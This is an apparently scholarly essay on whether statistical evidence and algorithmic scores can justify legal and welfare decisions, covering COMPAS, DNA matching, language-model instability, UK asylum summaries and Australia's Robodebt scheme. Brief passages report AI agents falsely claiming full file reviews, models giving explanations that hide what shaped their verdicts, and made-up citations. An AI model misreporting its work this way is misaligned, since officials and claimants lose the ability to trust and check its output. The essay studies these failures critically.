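Other accounts start from the state of mind that a verdict requires. Sarah Moss argues that legal proof requires knowledge. To know that Jones is guilty, a juror would have to rule out that he is the exception, which she cannot do from the 99% figure. In civil cases, Moss says, the court needs to know only that the defendant is probably liable. Even this takes more than assigning a probability above 50%, because on her view a probabilistic belief may or may not amount to knowledge. Her account would fit courts' reluctance to define reasonable doubt as a number. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, courts routinely strike down attempts by prosecutors and judges to do that.

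Krauss does not dispute that statistics may fail to provide knowledge, but asks why a defendant should have a right to it. He collected model jury instructions from four federal circuits, under which civil jurors decide only whether a claim is more likely true than not. Smartt (2020) argues in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration* that Moss's account also depends on a moral rule that we should reject. Under this rule, we must keep in mind that a person may be an exception to even a valid statistical generalisation. In *Legal proof should be justified belief of guilt*, Günther defends a less demanding alternative that requires justified belief instead of knowledge. This alternative still needs an explanation of why a 99% probability does not justify believing that Jones is guilty.

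Marcello Di Bello appeals instead to the risk of error. He argues that convicting a prisoner only on the evidence that he was in the yard makes the risk of a mistake too high, but he does not think this is true of convictions based on DNA matches or eyewitnesses. If the state charges the one innocent prisoner and presence in the yard is enough to convict, he is certain to lose, because the evidence against him is the same as the evidence against everyone else. With DNA evidence, an innocent person faces only the small chance of a false match.

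Chiao replies that this depends on whom we count. Suppose the prison is in a town with 9,900 other residents, all innocent, and that at first we suspect everybody. The rule "convict whoever was in the yard" then clears 9,900 of the 9,901 innocent people, but still convicts the innocent prisoner. Chiao's reply is correct, but as he himself says, a method does not become acceptable by ruling out people whom nobody seriously suspected.

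Fraud models raise the same issue, though less obviously. The stricter model in the earlier example flagged only 0.5% of honest claimants, so the average honest claimant was at little risk of being flagged. But the model will flag an honest claimant whose record resembles those of people who committed fraud, which puts her in much the same position as the innocent prisoner.

Di Bello's doctoral thesis, *Statistics and probability in criminal trials*, argues that a prosecutor must also offer a reasonably specific narrative of the crime. A fraud score contains no such narrative. It doesn't show which statement was false, when the claimant made it or what she knew at the time, so she has little to answer except the score itself.

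Bolinger explains the difference between the two kinds of evidence without assuming that statistics are defective in principle. Reaching a verdict means ending the inquiry and treating the matter as settled. She argues that this is rational only if the remaining doubt makes no difference to what one should do and one's confidence is resilient, meaning that new evidence is unlikely to change it much. Confidence based only on a group frequency is often fragile. A single clear photograph of Jones by the wall would reduce the 99% probability to almost nothing. Witness evidence can be fragile too, so the difference is one of degree, but I think it is the difference that matters most in practice, because an authority whose confidence is fragile should look for more evidence.

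All these accounts have to explain why a defendant convicted on bare statistics would have a complaint. Adams thinks that accounts based on knowledge or incentives tend to miss this, because such a conviction seems to wrong the defendant, not merely break a rule of good reasoning. He suggests that people have a right to security, which requires anyone who puts another person's important interests at risk to take care not to harm that person wrongfully. On his view, a state that relies on bare statistics has not taken that care.

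### Variables that people can foresee and avoid

In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, Jorgensen (who has also published as Bolinger) argues that the right to be "treated as an individual" is a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of law. She does not object to statistical inference as such, but the fact that some people break the law does not make it fair to impose extra burdens on others who happen to resemble them.

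She concludes from this that a variable must meet three conditions before criminal law may use it to predict wrongdoing. People must be able to control the variable. They must be able to find out that the authorities use it, so that they can avoid it or argue against its use. And if its use imposes burdens that people can't avoid, it must bring larger benefits to the same people. Race and sex fail the first condition. So do many things that people can change in theory but not in practice, such as living in a high-crime neighbourhood.

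The usual objection to publishing the variables is that offenders would game the system. Jorgensen answers that gaming is a problem only if people can easily change the variable without changing the conduct it stands for. If the police treat large purchases of ammonium nitrate fertiliser as a warning sign for bomb-making, publicity may discourage people from making bombs. This answer works less well for fraud models that use weak correlations, which a dishonest claimant who knew them might easily avoid. Jorgensen could reply that weak correlations are poor grounds for burdening anyone.

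Her conditions are best understood as limits on which statistics an authority may use at all, and they would rule out many variables that predict well. They do not separate individualised evidence from statistical evidence, because a model that used only avoidable, published variables could meet them and still produce only a group frequency.

### The cost of refusing statistics

If a court tried all 100 prisoners separately, convicting them all would produce 99 correct verdicts and one wrong one, and acquitting them all would produce the reverse. People commonly say that it is better to let ten guilty people go free than to convict one innocent person, but even that ratio favours conviction here. Counting errors alone would justify the acquittals only if a false conviction were more than 99 times as bad as a false acquittal. Chiao argues that the ratio must be finite, because otherwise no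 court that can make mistakes could ever convict anyone.

Krauss says that disregarding accurate evidence in court harms victims, their families and future victims, and that scholars who focus on fairness to the defendant tend to neglect these people. He starts from a presumption that all relevant evidence should be given the weight it deserves, and argues that the philosophical accounts do not overcome it.

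He also shows that courts accept statistics more often than the thought experiments suggest. When several companies made the same harmful drug and a patient could not prove whose pills she had taken, American courts have made each company pay in proportion to its market share. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the US Supreme Court let meat plant workers rely on average times from a sample to claim pay for the time they spent putting on protective gear. Courts also use statistics in cases about discrimination and toxic chemicals. In most of these cases the harm is clear, but individual proof is impossible or would cost too much.

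Refusing to treat statistics as proof can hurt the weaker party. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia presented statistics suggesting that people who killed white victims were far more likely to receive a death sentence than people who killed Black victims. The US Supreme Court rejected his claim by five votes to four because he had not shown that any official discriminated against him in particular.

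Proportional payment also solves a problem in one of the original thought experiments, Cohen's rodeo, where 1,000 people watch but only 499 paid. If tickets cost $1 and a 50.1% probability were enough to win against anyone, the organiser could sue everyone and collect $1,000, although he is owed only $501. Krauss suggests that each spectator could instead pay about half the price. But this works only because money can be divided. A court cannot find someone 50.1% guilty of fraud, and most of us would not want to divide the blame of a criminal conviction according to probability.

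Defenders of statistical evidence have shown that the requirement of individualised evidence has exceptions and prevents some correct verdicts, but not that an authority may skip the search for better evidence when it could easily find some. The prison yard example assumes that no better evidence can be found, which is rare in real investigations.

### Loomis: predicting an offence

Even if verdicts require individualised evidence, software might sometimes provide it. Schmidt and her colleagues test this on two American cases and reach opposite conclusions about them.

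Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. A judge sentenced him to six years in prison, partly because the COMPAS tool had rated him a high risk. Loomis argued that this violated his right to an individualised sentence, since the tool had only compared him with people like him.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence in 2016. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley agreed that COMPAS does not predict "the specific likelihood that an individual offender will re-offend", but said that the sentencing judge had other information about Loomis as well. The court allowed judges to consider the scores, for example when they set the conditions of someone's supervision, and it imposed several restrictions:

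- A judge may not use the score to decide whether to send someone to prison or how severe the sentence should be.
- The score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community.
- The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.
- A report that contains the scores must warn the judge about their limits. The warnings include that the company keeps its method secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not particular high-risk individuals, and that some studies have asked whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk. The report also had to say that nobody had yet completed a validation study on Wisconsin's own population.

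Read strictly, the restrictions leave the score little role in setting a prison term, because the judge must be able to justify the sentence without it. Schmidt and her colleagues worry that a judge who has seen an apparently objective score may give the other information too little weight.

Some argue that a severe sentence should never rest on a score from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, alone. The tool uses 137 items of information, but adding items only narrows the group of people with whom a defendant is compared. If a man with a high score never offends again, that needs no explanation. They contrast the score with testimony from a mother who has watched her son take harder drugs and get into more and more trouble with the law. If he suddenly stopped offending, we would look for a reason, such as a new relationship.

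This part of their case is less convincing than the argument about verdicts. A verdict concerns something that either happened or did not, whereas a judge deciding on bail or supervision has to assess a risk. Chiao argues that statistics are directly relevant when the legal question is itself about probability. The mother's prediction also relies on a generalisation about people whose lives are getting worse, and we have no reason to assume it is more accurate than the score. The complaint about fairness does still apply, because a longer sentence punishes a man partly for what other people with similar records did.

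### Chubbs: matching a trace

In 2012 California police arrested Martell Chubbs for the 1977 murder of a young woman. His DNA profile in a national database matched a trace from the crime scene, and no other evidence connected him to the crime. The laboratory that first analysed the trace estimated that one in 10,000 Black people would match it. A program called TrueAllele later calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion (1.62 × 10¹⁸) times more probable than a coincidental match with an unrelated Black person.

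To turn this number into a probability that Chubbs left the trace, we need to know how likely that was before the match. Schmidt and her colleagues assume that any of about 800,000 Black men in California at the time could have done it, and multiply:

1/800,000 × 1.62 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 2 × 10¹²

The odds are then about two trillion to one that Chubbs was the source. The laboratory's figure instead gives odds of 10,000 to 800,000, or 1 to 80, which is a probability of about 1%. We would expect about 80 other men in the state to match. The evidence was therefore either overwhelming or almost worthless without further support, depending on which analysis was right. The company behind TrueAllele treats its method as a trade secret, which makes it hard for a defendant to test which one was.

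Schmidt and her colleagues set this problem aside and ask whether the match would be individualised evidence if the program's figure were correct. They think it would, because the reasoning is an inference to the best explanation. One chain of events explains the match if Chubbs left the trace, whereas otherwise we need both an unknown offender and an enormous coincidence. A less probable account of the evidence can still be true, but it would be strange, so the match gives normic support after all. Krauss credits Enoch and Fisher with an earlier version of this idea.

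The same reasoning doesn't work in the prison yard. "Jones and 98 others attacked the guard" explains the 99% figure no better than "the 99 prisoners other than Jones attacked the guard". It also doesn't work for a weaker DNA match that leaves a 5% chance that someone else was the source, because a coincidence with that probability is unremarkable. Schmidt and her colleagues admit they can't say exactly where the threshold lies.

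A DNA match is stronger evidence of guilt than a COMPAS score partly because its probability is so extreme, but also because the program compares a trace from the crime with the defendant's own DNA. COMPAS has no such trace, since the offence it predicts has not happened. The DNA figure covers only the chance of a coincidental match. It does not include the chance that someone mixed up the samples, which is small but much larger than one in a quintillion, or the chance that the person who left the trace was not the killer.

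Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016, so no jury ever decided whether the match was enough.

### Whether the argument reaches benefit decisions

A fraud score usually resembles the COMPAS score more than the DNA match. Claimants who share characteristics such as age, household type or claim history get similar scores, whatever each of them did. But a model's output isn't always bare statistical evidence. Suppose a model gives a high score because wages from an undeclared job are arriving in the claimant's bank account. The payments are traces of what she did, and the job would explain them well. But the evidence is then the bank record, which an official can read and ask her about. The score adds only a reason to look, and if it combines such traces with group characteristics, the official may be unable to tell which of them raised it.

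The argument also applies to benefit authorities, although they ordinarily have to meet only the civil standard of proof. The blue bus case was about that standard, and the company's 80% share exceeded it. Ross notes that almost all the philosophical accounts treat civil and criminal cases alike. Relying on scores also harms more honest people when the standard is lower. If an authority demanded money back from everyone with a calibrated 60% risk of having been overpaid, 40% of those people would owe nothing.

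The exceptions that courts make in civil cases offer little help here because they mostly cover situations in which nobody can find out who caused the harm. But a benefit authority can usually ask for a bank statement, a tenancy agreement or a letter from an employer, any of which may overturn a high score. Some agencies have nevertheless issued debts without asking for such evidence.

Choosing which claims to review is different, because the authority makes no finding about the claimant. Holm (2023), in *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making*, would extend the argument even to some of these decisions. He holds that when an authority gives or denies people something according to whether they have a certain property, it should be justified in believing that they have it, and that statistics alone don't justify that belief. In one of his examples, a tool that screens reports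 of child mistreatment gives a child named Hannah a risk score of 3 out of 10, and nobody visits her.

Holm thinks other considerations can outweigh this reason. He finds it hard to accept that hospitals should stop using software to decide which diabetic patients see an eye specialist, and says that anyone who uses such a system should explain why the gain is worth it. For fraud reviews, this is much easier to explain if the claimant keeps receiving her payments during the review than if the authority suspends them because of the score.

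## What generative models change

A fraud score reflects only the characteristics that an analyst chose to record. A language model can read the claimant's letters, bank statements and interview answers, which often contain evidence specific to that person, and it can write a recommendation with reasons. But it can produce different recommendations from the same file, and its text may include made-up facts or sources. The stated reasons also may not be what produced the recommendation. Fixing one of these problems can leave the others in place.

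### From a case file to a recommendation

When an official uses a generative model to draft a decision on a benefit claim, software first combines the official's instructions, the relevant rules and the claimant's documents into one long text. If the file is very long, the software may include only passages selected by a search, and the model has no access to the rest.

The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model computes a score z for every token that could come next. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

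p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The software draws each new token at random according to these probabilities. T is the "temperature", which controls how much the draw favours the likeliest tokens. Many current models write a long passage of reasoning before the recommendation, so one random choice early in that passage can change what the model recommends.

In a simplified case, a model chooses only between "grant" and "refuse". At a temperature of 1, it gives "grant" a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds become 81 to 1, or about 99%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "grant" approaches 100%.

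At a temperature of 1, an official who runs the file twice will get two grants 81% of the time, two refusals 1% of the time, and one of each 18% of the time. Two runs give different results with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a grant. If 1,000 people had claims exactly like this one and the authority ran each file once, about 100 of them would get a refusal by chance.

The authority can remove most of this chance. It can set the temperature to zero, or fix the "seed", the starting number for the random draws, so that every rerun repeats them. In this example, about one seed in ten leads to a refusal, and an authority that happened to fix one of those would refuse the claim every time. It can also run the model on the file several times and use the majority result. With three runs, the chance of a refusal falls from 10% to 2.8%, and with 11 runs to about 0.03%.

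Taking the majority answer from repeated runs does not make it correct. If a model finds a claimant entitled to a benefit in 90% of runs, but the claimant is not entitled, a single run is wrong 90% of the time and a majority of 11 runs is wrong almost every time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a model that compares texts needed 11 runs on average before the majority had a 95% probability of matching its own verdict over 50 runs. This helps in deciding how many runs to use, but the 50-run verdict can also be wrong.

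### Different answers to the same question

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three leading models of 2024 on 500 questions from US federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one. For each question, the models received the facts and the best arguments for each side, and had to choose which side should win. Each model answered every question 20 times with the temperature set to zero. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%.

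Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the companies' servers may do the sums in different orders or on different hardware, although outsiders can't confirm this. *STALE* (2026) also lists batching, in which a server processes several requests together. A tiny difference changes the answer only if two tokens are almost tied for most likely, but after that the two texts can diverge completely.

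These models are old, and the questions were hard enough to divide experienced judges. Newer studies mostly measure models that grade or compare texts, and their results vary widely. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro made 50 comparisons ten times each at a temperature of zero and gave the same verdict every time on 80% of them. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) compared two closely matched models and found that 21.2% of outcomes changed on an identical rerun. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 classified 774 reports eight times each and gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them.

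Much of the variation probably depends on how close the cases are. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that one grading model changed its verdict only on items it gave an average probability between 40% and 60%. This is reassuring for clear claims, but claimants most need a careful decision when their claims are close.

Generative models make some mistakes even on easy tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 short tasks that most people can do, such as counting objects in a picture or reordering letters. The tasks came in groups of four closely related versions. The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try. The researchers also measured how often a model would get all four versions right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure,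 and the best reached 92%.

If each answer had a separate 3% chance of being wrong, a model would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher because errors cluster on particular tasks. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model failed on every run, and half from tasks that it failed on only some runs. A majority vote can help only with tasks that the model fails on some runs.

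We can't read these figures as error rates for casework. Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one model had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On text-only tasks, the nine best models passed the 16-answer test for 83% to 97% of the groups. But case files contain scanned letters and handwriting, so the image errors matter too.

In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) used real records of people seeking homelessness services in St. Louis. They had two small models compare pairs of households, then combined the answers into a ranking by vulnerability. When they repeated the procedure with the same model and data, the correlation between the two rankings was between 0.03 and 0.48, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Some of the difference may come from the procedure, which compared a random 40% of the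 pairs.

In a simpler test with ten published pairs of households, larger models mostly repeated their choices. To keep the real records confidential, the researchers used small models that they could run on their own computers. An agency with the same concern may also end up with a weaker model than the best on the market.

### Facts and sources that do not exist

A legal citation made up by a generative model can look normal, because the model has learned what citations look like. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a barrister's running list, reached 100 suspected or confirmed British cases in October. The list includes only cases that somebody noticed, so it doesn't measure how often models invent citations.

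Official decisions have raised the same suspicion. According to The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use*, a judge found that key government evidence against a Moroccan woman's asylum claim did not exist. The judge suggested that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, may have relied on AI-generated information. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that a Canadian adjudicator relied on a "phantom" citation when removing a man's refugee status. A Federal Court judge said that the error undermined the decision. A missing source doesn't prove that anyone used AI, since people also copy references wrongly, but in either case the person affected can't respond to evidence that nobody can find.

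Software can catch some of what a generative model invents. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes a system that extracts legal issues and references from court judgments, then deletes any reference that does not appear in the judgment. The check is useful because two runs with identical settings invented different references. But a check like this can't detect a real reference attached to the wrong point, or an important fact that the model left out. The two runs also divided only 30 of 50 judgments into the same issues.

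A model may also give a false account of its own work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* examined whether AI agents that had to review a set of files claimed a full review, or failed to disclose the gaps, when they had not read everything. The researchers could check this because they had a record of which files and lines each agent had opened. An authority could keep the same kind of record when a model reviews a case file.

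### Reasons that may not explain the answer

When a model writes that a claim fails "because her savings exceed the limit", it produces the explanation one token at a time, like the rest of the text. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what actually led to the answer. One test is to change the input and check whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the change. *MARO* (2026) cites an experiment by Marioriyad and colleagues in which cues planted in the instructions shifted the verdicts of models that judge texts, usually without being mentioned in the models' explanations. In a benefit office, the cue might be a note that a previous official suspected fraud. The model's draft could then recommend refusal and cite only a missing bank statement, even though the model would have recommended payment without the note.

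A model's explanation can also contradict the answer that follows it. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which a model made an error while carrying out a simple text procedure. In 42 of them, the model derived the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer. Most of the 132 cases came from small models.

Models' explanations of their work can be accurate. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), language models built tools for predicting risk in child welfare, where it is easy to predict the wrong thing. Without a hint, GPT-6 Astra mentioned this problem in 28 of 30 runs but never acted on it. It still described what it had built accurately in all 30. With some context added to the instructions, it built the right kind of tool every time.

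An official usually can't tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one by reading it. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked a legal expert to review pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions on the same question. The expert found no unsound legal analysis in any of them. The opposite conclusions came from different weightings of the arguments, so the losing side could have received an equally competent opinion in its favour.

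An unfaithful reason can still justify a decision. If the claimant's savings exceed the limit, she is not entitled to the benefit, whatever led the model to say so, and the official can confirm the amount from a bank statement. Unfaithful reasons are much more dangerous when the decision depends on judgement, such as whether a claimant is telling the truth. Her nationality might then change the model's conclusion without being mentioned in the draft.

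### Finding evidence in a file

The best argument for using these models is that they can lead an official to evidence about the individual. In the earlier example of undeclared wages, a fraud score gave the official only a reason to look at the bank record. A language model can also direct the official to a specific page of the statements, such as page 14. The evidence is still the statement, so if that page shows no wages, the official should disregard the model's report, however confidently it is worded.

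If a model writes "The file suggests that she concealed income" without a reference, an official who relied on that sentence would be treating the model's output as evidence. Its value would depend on how often the model is right when it makes such claims about similar files. The official would again be relying on a group frequency, and probably one that nobody has measured.

References help an official check what the model found, but not what it missed, such as a letter that clears the claimant. Some files also need more interpretation than a model can provide. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), Moon, Tamura and colleagues worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that worried about staying involved with some families for too long. They used a language model to find case notes relevant to the goals in each family's plan. The model could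 signal progress and gaps, but it failed to detect developments that only a trained social worker would recognise, which is where staff most wanted help.

It would be unfair to compare models with a perfectly consistent official, because human judgment varies too. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites research finding that differences in examiners' strictness changed about one pass or fail result in 25 in clinical examinations for British doctors. In another study it cites, 28 people who graded programming work with a shared marking guide hardly agreed with one another, and were inconsistent when they regraded the same work. In surveys, according to *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people gave the same answer to reworded questions about 85% of the time, and models 90% to 100%. Even on the tasks in *Humanity's First Exam*, individual human raters scored 91%, below the best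 models' scores on a single try.

A model could therefore make decisions more consistent, at least in routine cases. But its mistakes may be harder to escape. Two caseworkers often miss different things, so a second opinion can help. If every office uses the same model, a claimant with an unusual file may face the same mistake everywhere. Switching to another company's model won't always help. Kelly and colleagues describe a group of four related tasks given to 18 models from three companies, in which 15 of the models failed the same task.

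### Summaries of asylum interviews in Britain

The Home Office uses two language-model tools in its work on asylum claims, described in its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). One summarises the transcript of a claimant's interview, which can be more than 50 pages long. The other, a search tool, uses the department's policy notes to answer officials' questions about conditions in the claimant's country. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), a report by the campaign group Open Rights Group, says that all asylum decision-makers have had the search tool since July 2025 and the summary tool since April 2026. It also says that both run on GPT-4o, one of the models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found unstable, although summarising an interview is a different task from deciding an appeal.

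The government stresses that people make the decisions. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, says that officials cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim. The Home Office told WIRED much the same, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The borders inspector had already described the "effectiveness and reliability" of one of the tools as "varied".

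In the 2024 pilots, specialists checked every summary before officials saw it, and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or incomplete. Officials who had a summary spent 32% less time reviewing a transcript, or 23 minutes on average. Checks on a sample of decisions found similar quality with and without the tool, but the pilots were small and relied on participants' own logs.

The summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. The summaries were therefore a poor way to find evidence. The search tool did give references, and users said it provided enough information and references for 82% of their queries. Officials also had to open the full policy note.

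The Home Office now checks far fewer summaries. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) cites freedom of information replies covering 203 checks since the rollout, of which 139 passed and 45, or 22%, failed. The failure rate in the pilot was 9%, but the Home Office may have used different criteria then, so the rise does not prove that the tool got worse. According to Open Rights Group, the Home Office checked 0.3% of summaries between April and July. Illingworth gets about the same figure, but he had to estimate the total number of summaries from the department's monthly caseload.

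A summary fails if the specialists find that it does not help an official understand the case, or if it scores too low on factual consistency. They also score whether it omits the most important facts, but a summary cannot fail on that score alone. Claimants would be well placed to notice such an omission, but the Home Office does not tell them that it has used AI, and Illingworth says they may correct the interview record but not see the summary. A legal opinion quoted by EIN, an immigration law website, warns that the tools may "filter out" crucial information.

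Ministers say that officials still read every document. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved were previously spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that officials read the summary instead. This doesn't quite follow, because someone who already knows the outline of a story can read 50 pages faster without skipping any. The pilot measured only the time, so it cannot show whether officials read the transcripts faster or read less of them.

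Other British authorities use similar tools. Illingworth notes that the courts service, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate have listed summarising tools in the government's public register of algorithms. The Home Office had not yet listed its asylum tools.

### Whether unexplainable systems violate due process

The US Constitution forbids the government to take away life, liberty or property without "due process of law". For many decisions, including cuts to some benefits, courts have interpreted this to require notice of the reasons and a fair opportunity to contest them. Rane (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argues that AI systems whose behaviour even their creators can't explain are "fundamentally incompatible" with due process. Her argument is roughly this:

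1. A person has a right to know why the government made a decision, so that she can challenge the reasons.
2. Nobody can yet fully explain why a large modern model produced a particular output.
3. If such a model makes the decision, the government therefore cannot give the person the real reasons, even if it discloses everything it knows about the model.

Rane concludes that authorities should not use these systems for decisions that require due process. She argues that a language model's ability to explain itself does not solve the problem, because its explanations are often false but very believable. The experiments on planted cues support her concern, but GPT-6 Astra's accurate descriptions of its own work show that not every kind of explanation is often false.

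One of her main examples is *K.W. v. Armstrong*, which a federal court in Idaho decided in 2016. The state's health department had used a statistical tool to cut the support budgets of adults with developmental disabilities. The department built the tool from only 733 records after discarding more than half of the data, and by its own estimate the tool would give 15% of people too little money. The court rejected the department's claim that the details were a trade secret, and it found a violation of due process because the notices made it very difficult for people to find out why their budgets had fallen.

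The case shows why notice matters, but not that unexplainable models are incompatible with due process. The Idaho tool calculated budgets in a spreadsheet, and the department could have explained it much better than it did. Rane herself accepts that people can understand simple regressions and shallow decision trees if they can see the details. *Loomis* doesn't settle the question either. The company that sold COMPAS kept its method secret, so the court never learned how hard the method would have been to explain.

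The second step of the argument also seems to apply to people. Nobody can trace what happened in a judge's brain, and judges may be unaware of what influenced them. Rane replies that we can hold humans accountable for lying and can usually rely on them to mean the same things by their words as we do. This is a good reason to want a human who answers for the decision, but a weaker reason to reject every use of a model, because an official can check a model's suggestion and take responsibility for the reasons she gives.

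I think Rane is right about decisions that the model makes. If the notice contains only the model's explanation, the claimant could refute every stated reason without addressing what produced the result. But her conclusion is too broad if it also covers models that only locate evidence. When an official bases a finding on page 14 of a bank statement, the notice can cite that page, and the claimant can dispute it without knowing anything about the model.

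The asylum summaries fall between these two cases. An official may give honest reasons for refusing a claim without knowing that the summary left out the claimant's most important point. The Home Office could reduce that risk without interpretability research by adding transcript references to each summary and letting the claimant read the summary before anyone relies on it.

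## When a flag is treated as proof

After a computer system flags someone, an official can look for evidence about that person before making a finding. Several governments have skipped that step. They sent people notices generated from the computer's output, then made findings against those who did not disprove what the notices said.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. The prosecutor bears the burden in a criminal trial, so a defendant can say nothing and still be acquitted if the prosecution's evidence is weak. A person who applies for benefits generally has to show that she qualifies. But an authority that wants money back, or accuses her of fraud, generally has to show that it overpaid her or that she lied.

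The burden of proof can reasonably shift during a case. If an authority finds undeclared wages in a claimant's bank account, it can ask her to explain them, and rely on the bank record if she doesn't. But an authority reverses the burden when it sends an automated notice without evidence that would justify a finding, then counts the person's silence as proof.

Failing to reply to an agency's letter is weak evidence that someone owes money if people who owe nothing often fail to reply too. Suppose an agency writes to 1,000 people about a discrepancy in their records, and it did overpay 300 of them. Of those 300, 70% don't reply, and neither do 60% of the other 700, because letters go astray and people can't find their old payslips. The agency therefore gets no reply from 210 people who owe money and 420 who don't. A missing reply raises the probability of an overpayment only from 30% to 33%,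 and if the agency raises a debt against all 630 people, two in three of the debts are wrong.

There is still a case for asking the person first, because she knows where she worked, and an agency that dropped every unanswered case would write off 210 real debts in this example. In *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017), Meers, Durvasula and colleagues at Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, which handles complaints about government, point out that online tax returns also rely on what people enter themselves. But a tax return covers a recent period, people know to keep records for it, and most are still in touch with the tax office. A demand for payslips from five years ago, sent to an old address, is much harder to answer.

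Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, argues that what matters most about a welfare algorithm is who bears the consequences of its errors. When the burden of proof is reversed, most of them fall on the recipient, who has to find evidence against the notice or pay. The agency then has little reason to send fewer wrong notices.

### Robodebt: a year's wages in every fortnight

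"Robodebt" is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from about July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, which recipients reported at the time. The tax office also had income figures from employers, but these usually covered a longer period, often the whole tax year. The department's software spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in that period and compared the result with what the person had reported.

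Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting no income. The software divides her annual earnings of A$26,000 by 26 and assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight. She therefore appears to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits.

The size of her calculated debt depends on the income test. In a simplified test, the first A$100 of income a fortnight has no effect on the benefit, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would reduce her benefit by A$450. Over 13 fortnights, the software calculates an overpayment of A$5,850, and a 10% penalty brings the total to A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

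Averaging can also err in the recipient's favour. Suppose someone is on benefits all year and alternates between earning nothing one fortnight and A$150 the next. Under the same test, the benefit should fall by A$25 in every second fortnight. The average of A$75 is below the A$100 limit, so the software would calculate no deduction. Averaging is reliable only when income is steady, and people who claim benefits for part of a year often do so because their income varies.

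More precise records would have prevented the woman's debt. If her employer had given the exact dates of her job, the software would have assigned A$2,000 to each fortnight she worked and nothing to the rest. But employers only had to give the tax year. Her A$26,000 in wages and her reports of zero income were both correct, so the mismatch that first drew attention to her was not evidence of a mistake.

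The department had known about the problem for years. According to Meers and colleagues, its staff had investigated mismatches with tax data since 1991, about 20,000 a year before the scheme. An officer would ask the person for payslips and, if that failed, generally use a legal power to get payroll records from the employer. Internal guidelines allowed averaging only after the officer had tried "every possible means" of finding the actual income, and warned that averaging could make a debt too high or too low.

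Under Robodebt, the department sent about 20,000 letters a week. It could work at that scale because it no longer asked employers for the fortnightly figures.

### A letter, a deadline and a debt

Justice Murphy described the procedure in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a Federal Court of Australia class action by recipients. When the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system sent the person a letter with a deadline to confirm or update her income. If she sent nothing, or too little to explain the mismatch, the system treated her earlier reports as wrong and the averaged amounts as her actual earnings, then sent her a notice of debt. If she didn't pay, the government could take the money from her bank account or her tax refund.

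Replying did not always help. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, investigated the scheme in 2022 and 2023. Its overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes people who went online and correctly confirmed the yearly total, without being warned that the system would then average it and raise a debt.

Many others never replied. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% made contact. The department wrote to former recipients at the addresses it had on file, which could be years out of date. It left its compliance team's phone number out of the letters to push people online. The department's website had told recipients to keep payslips for six months, but the letters asked about income from up to five years earlier, and some employers had since closed. By late January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaged income against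 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online process.

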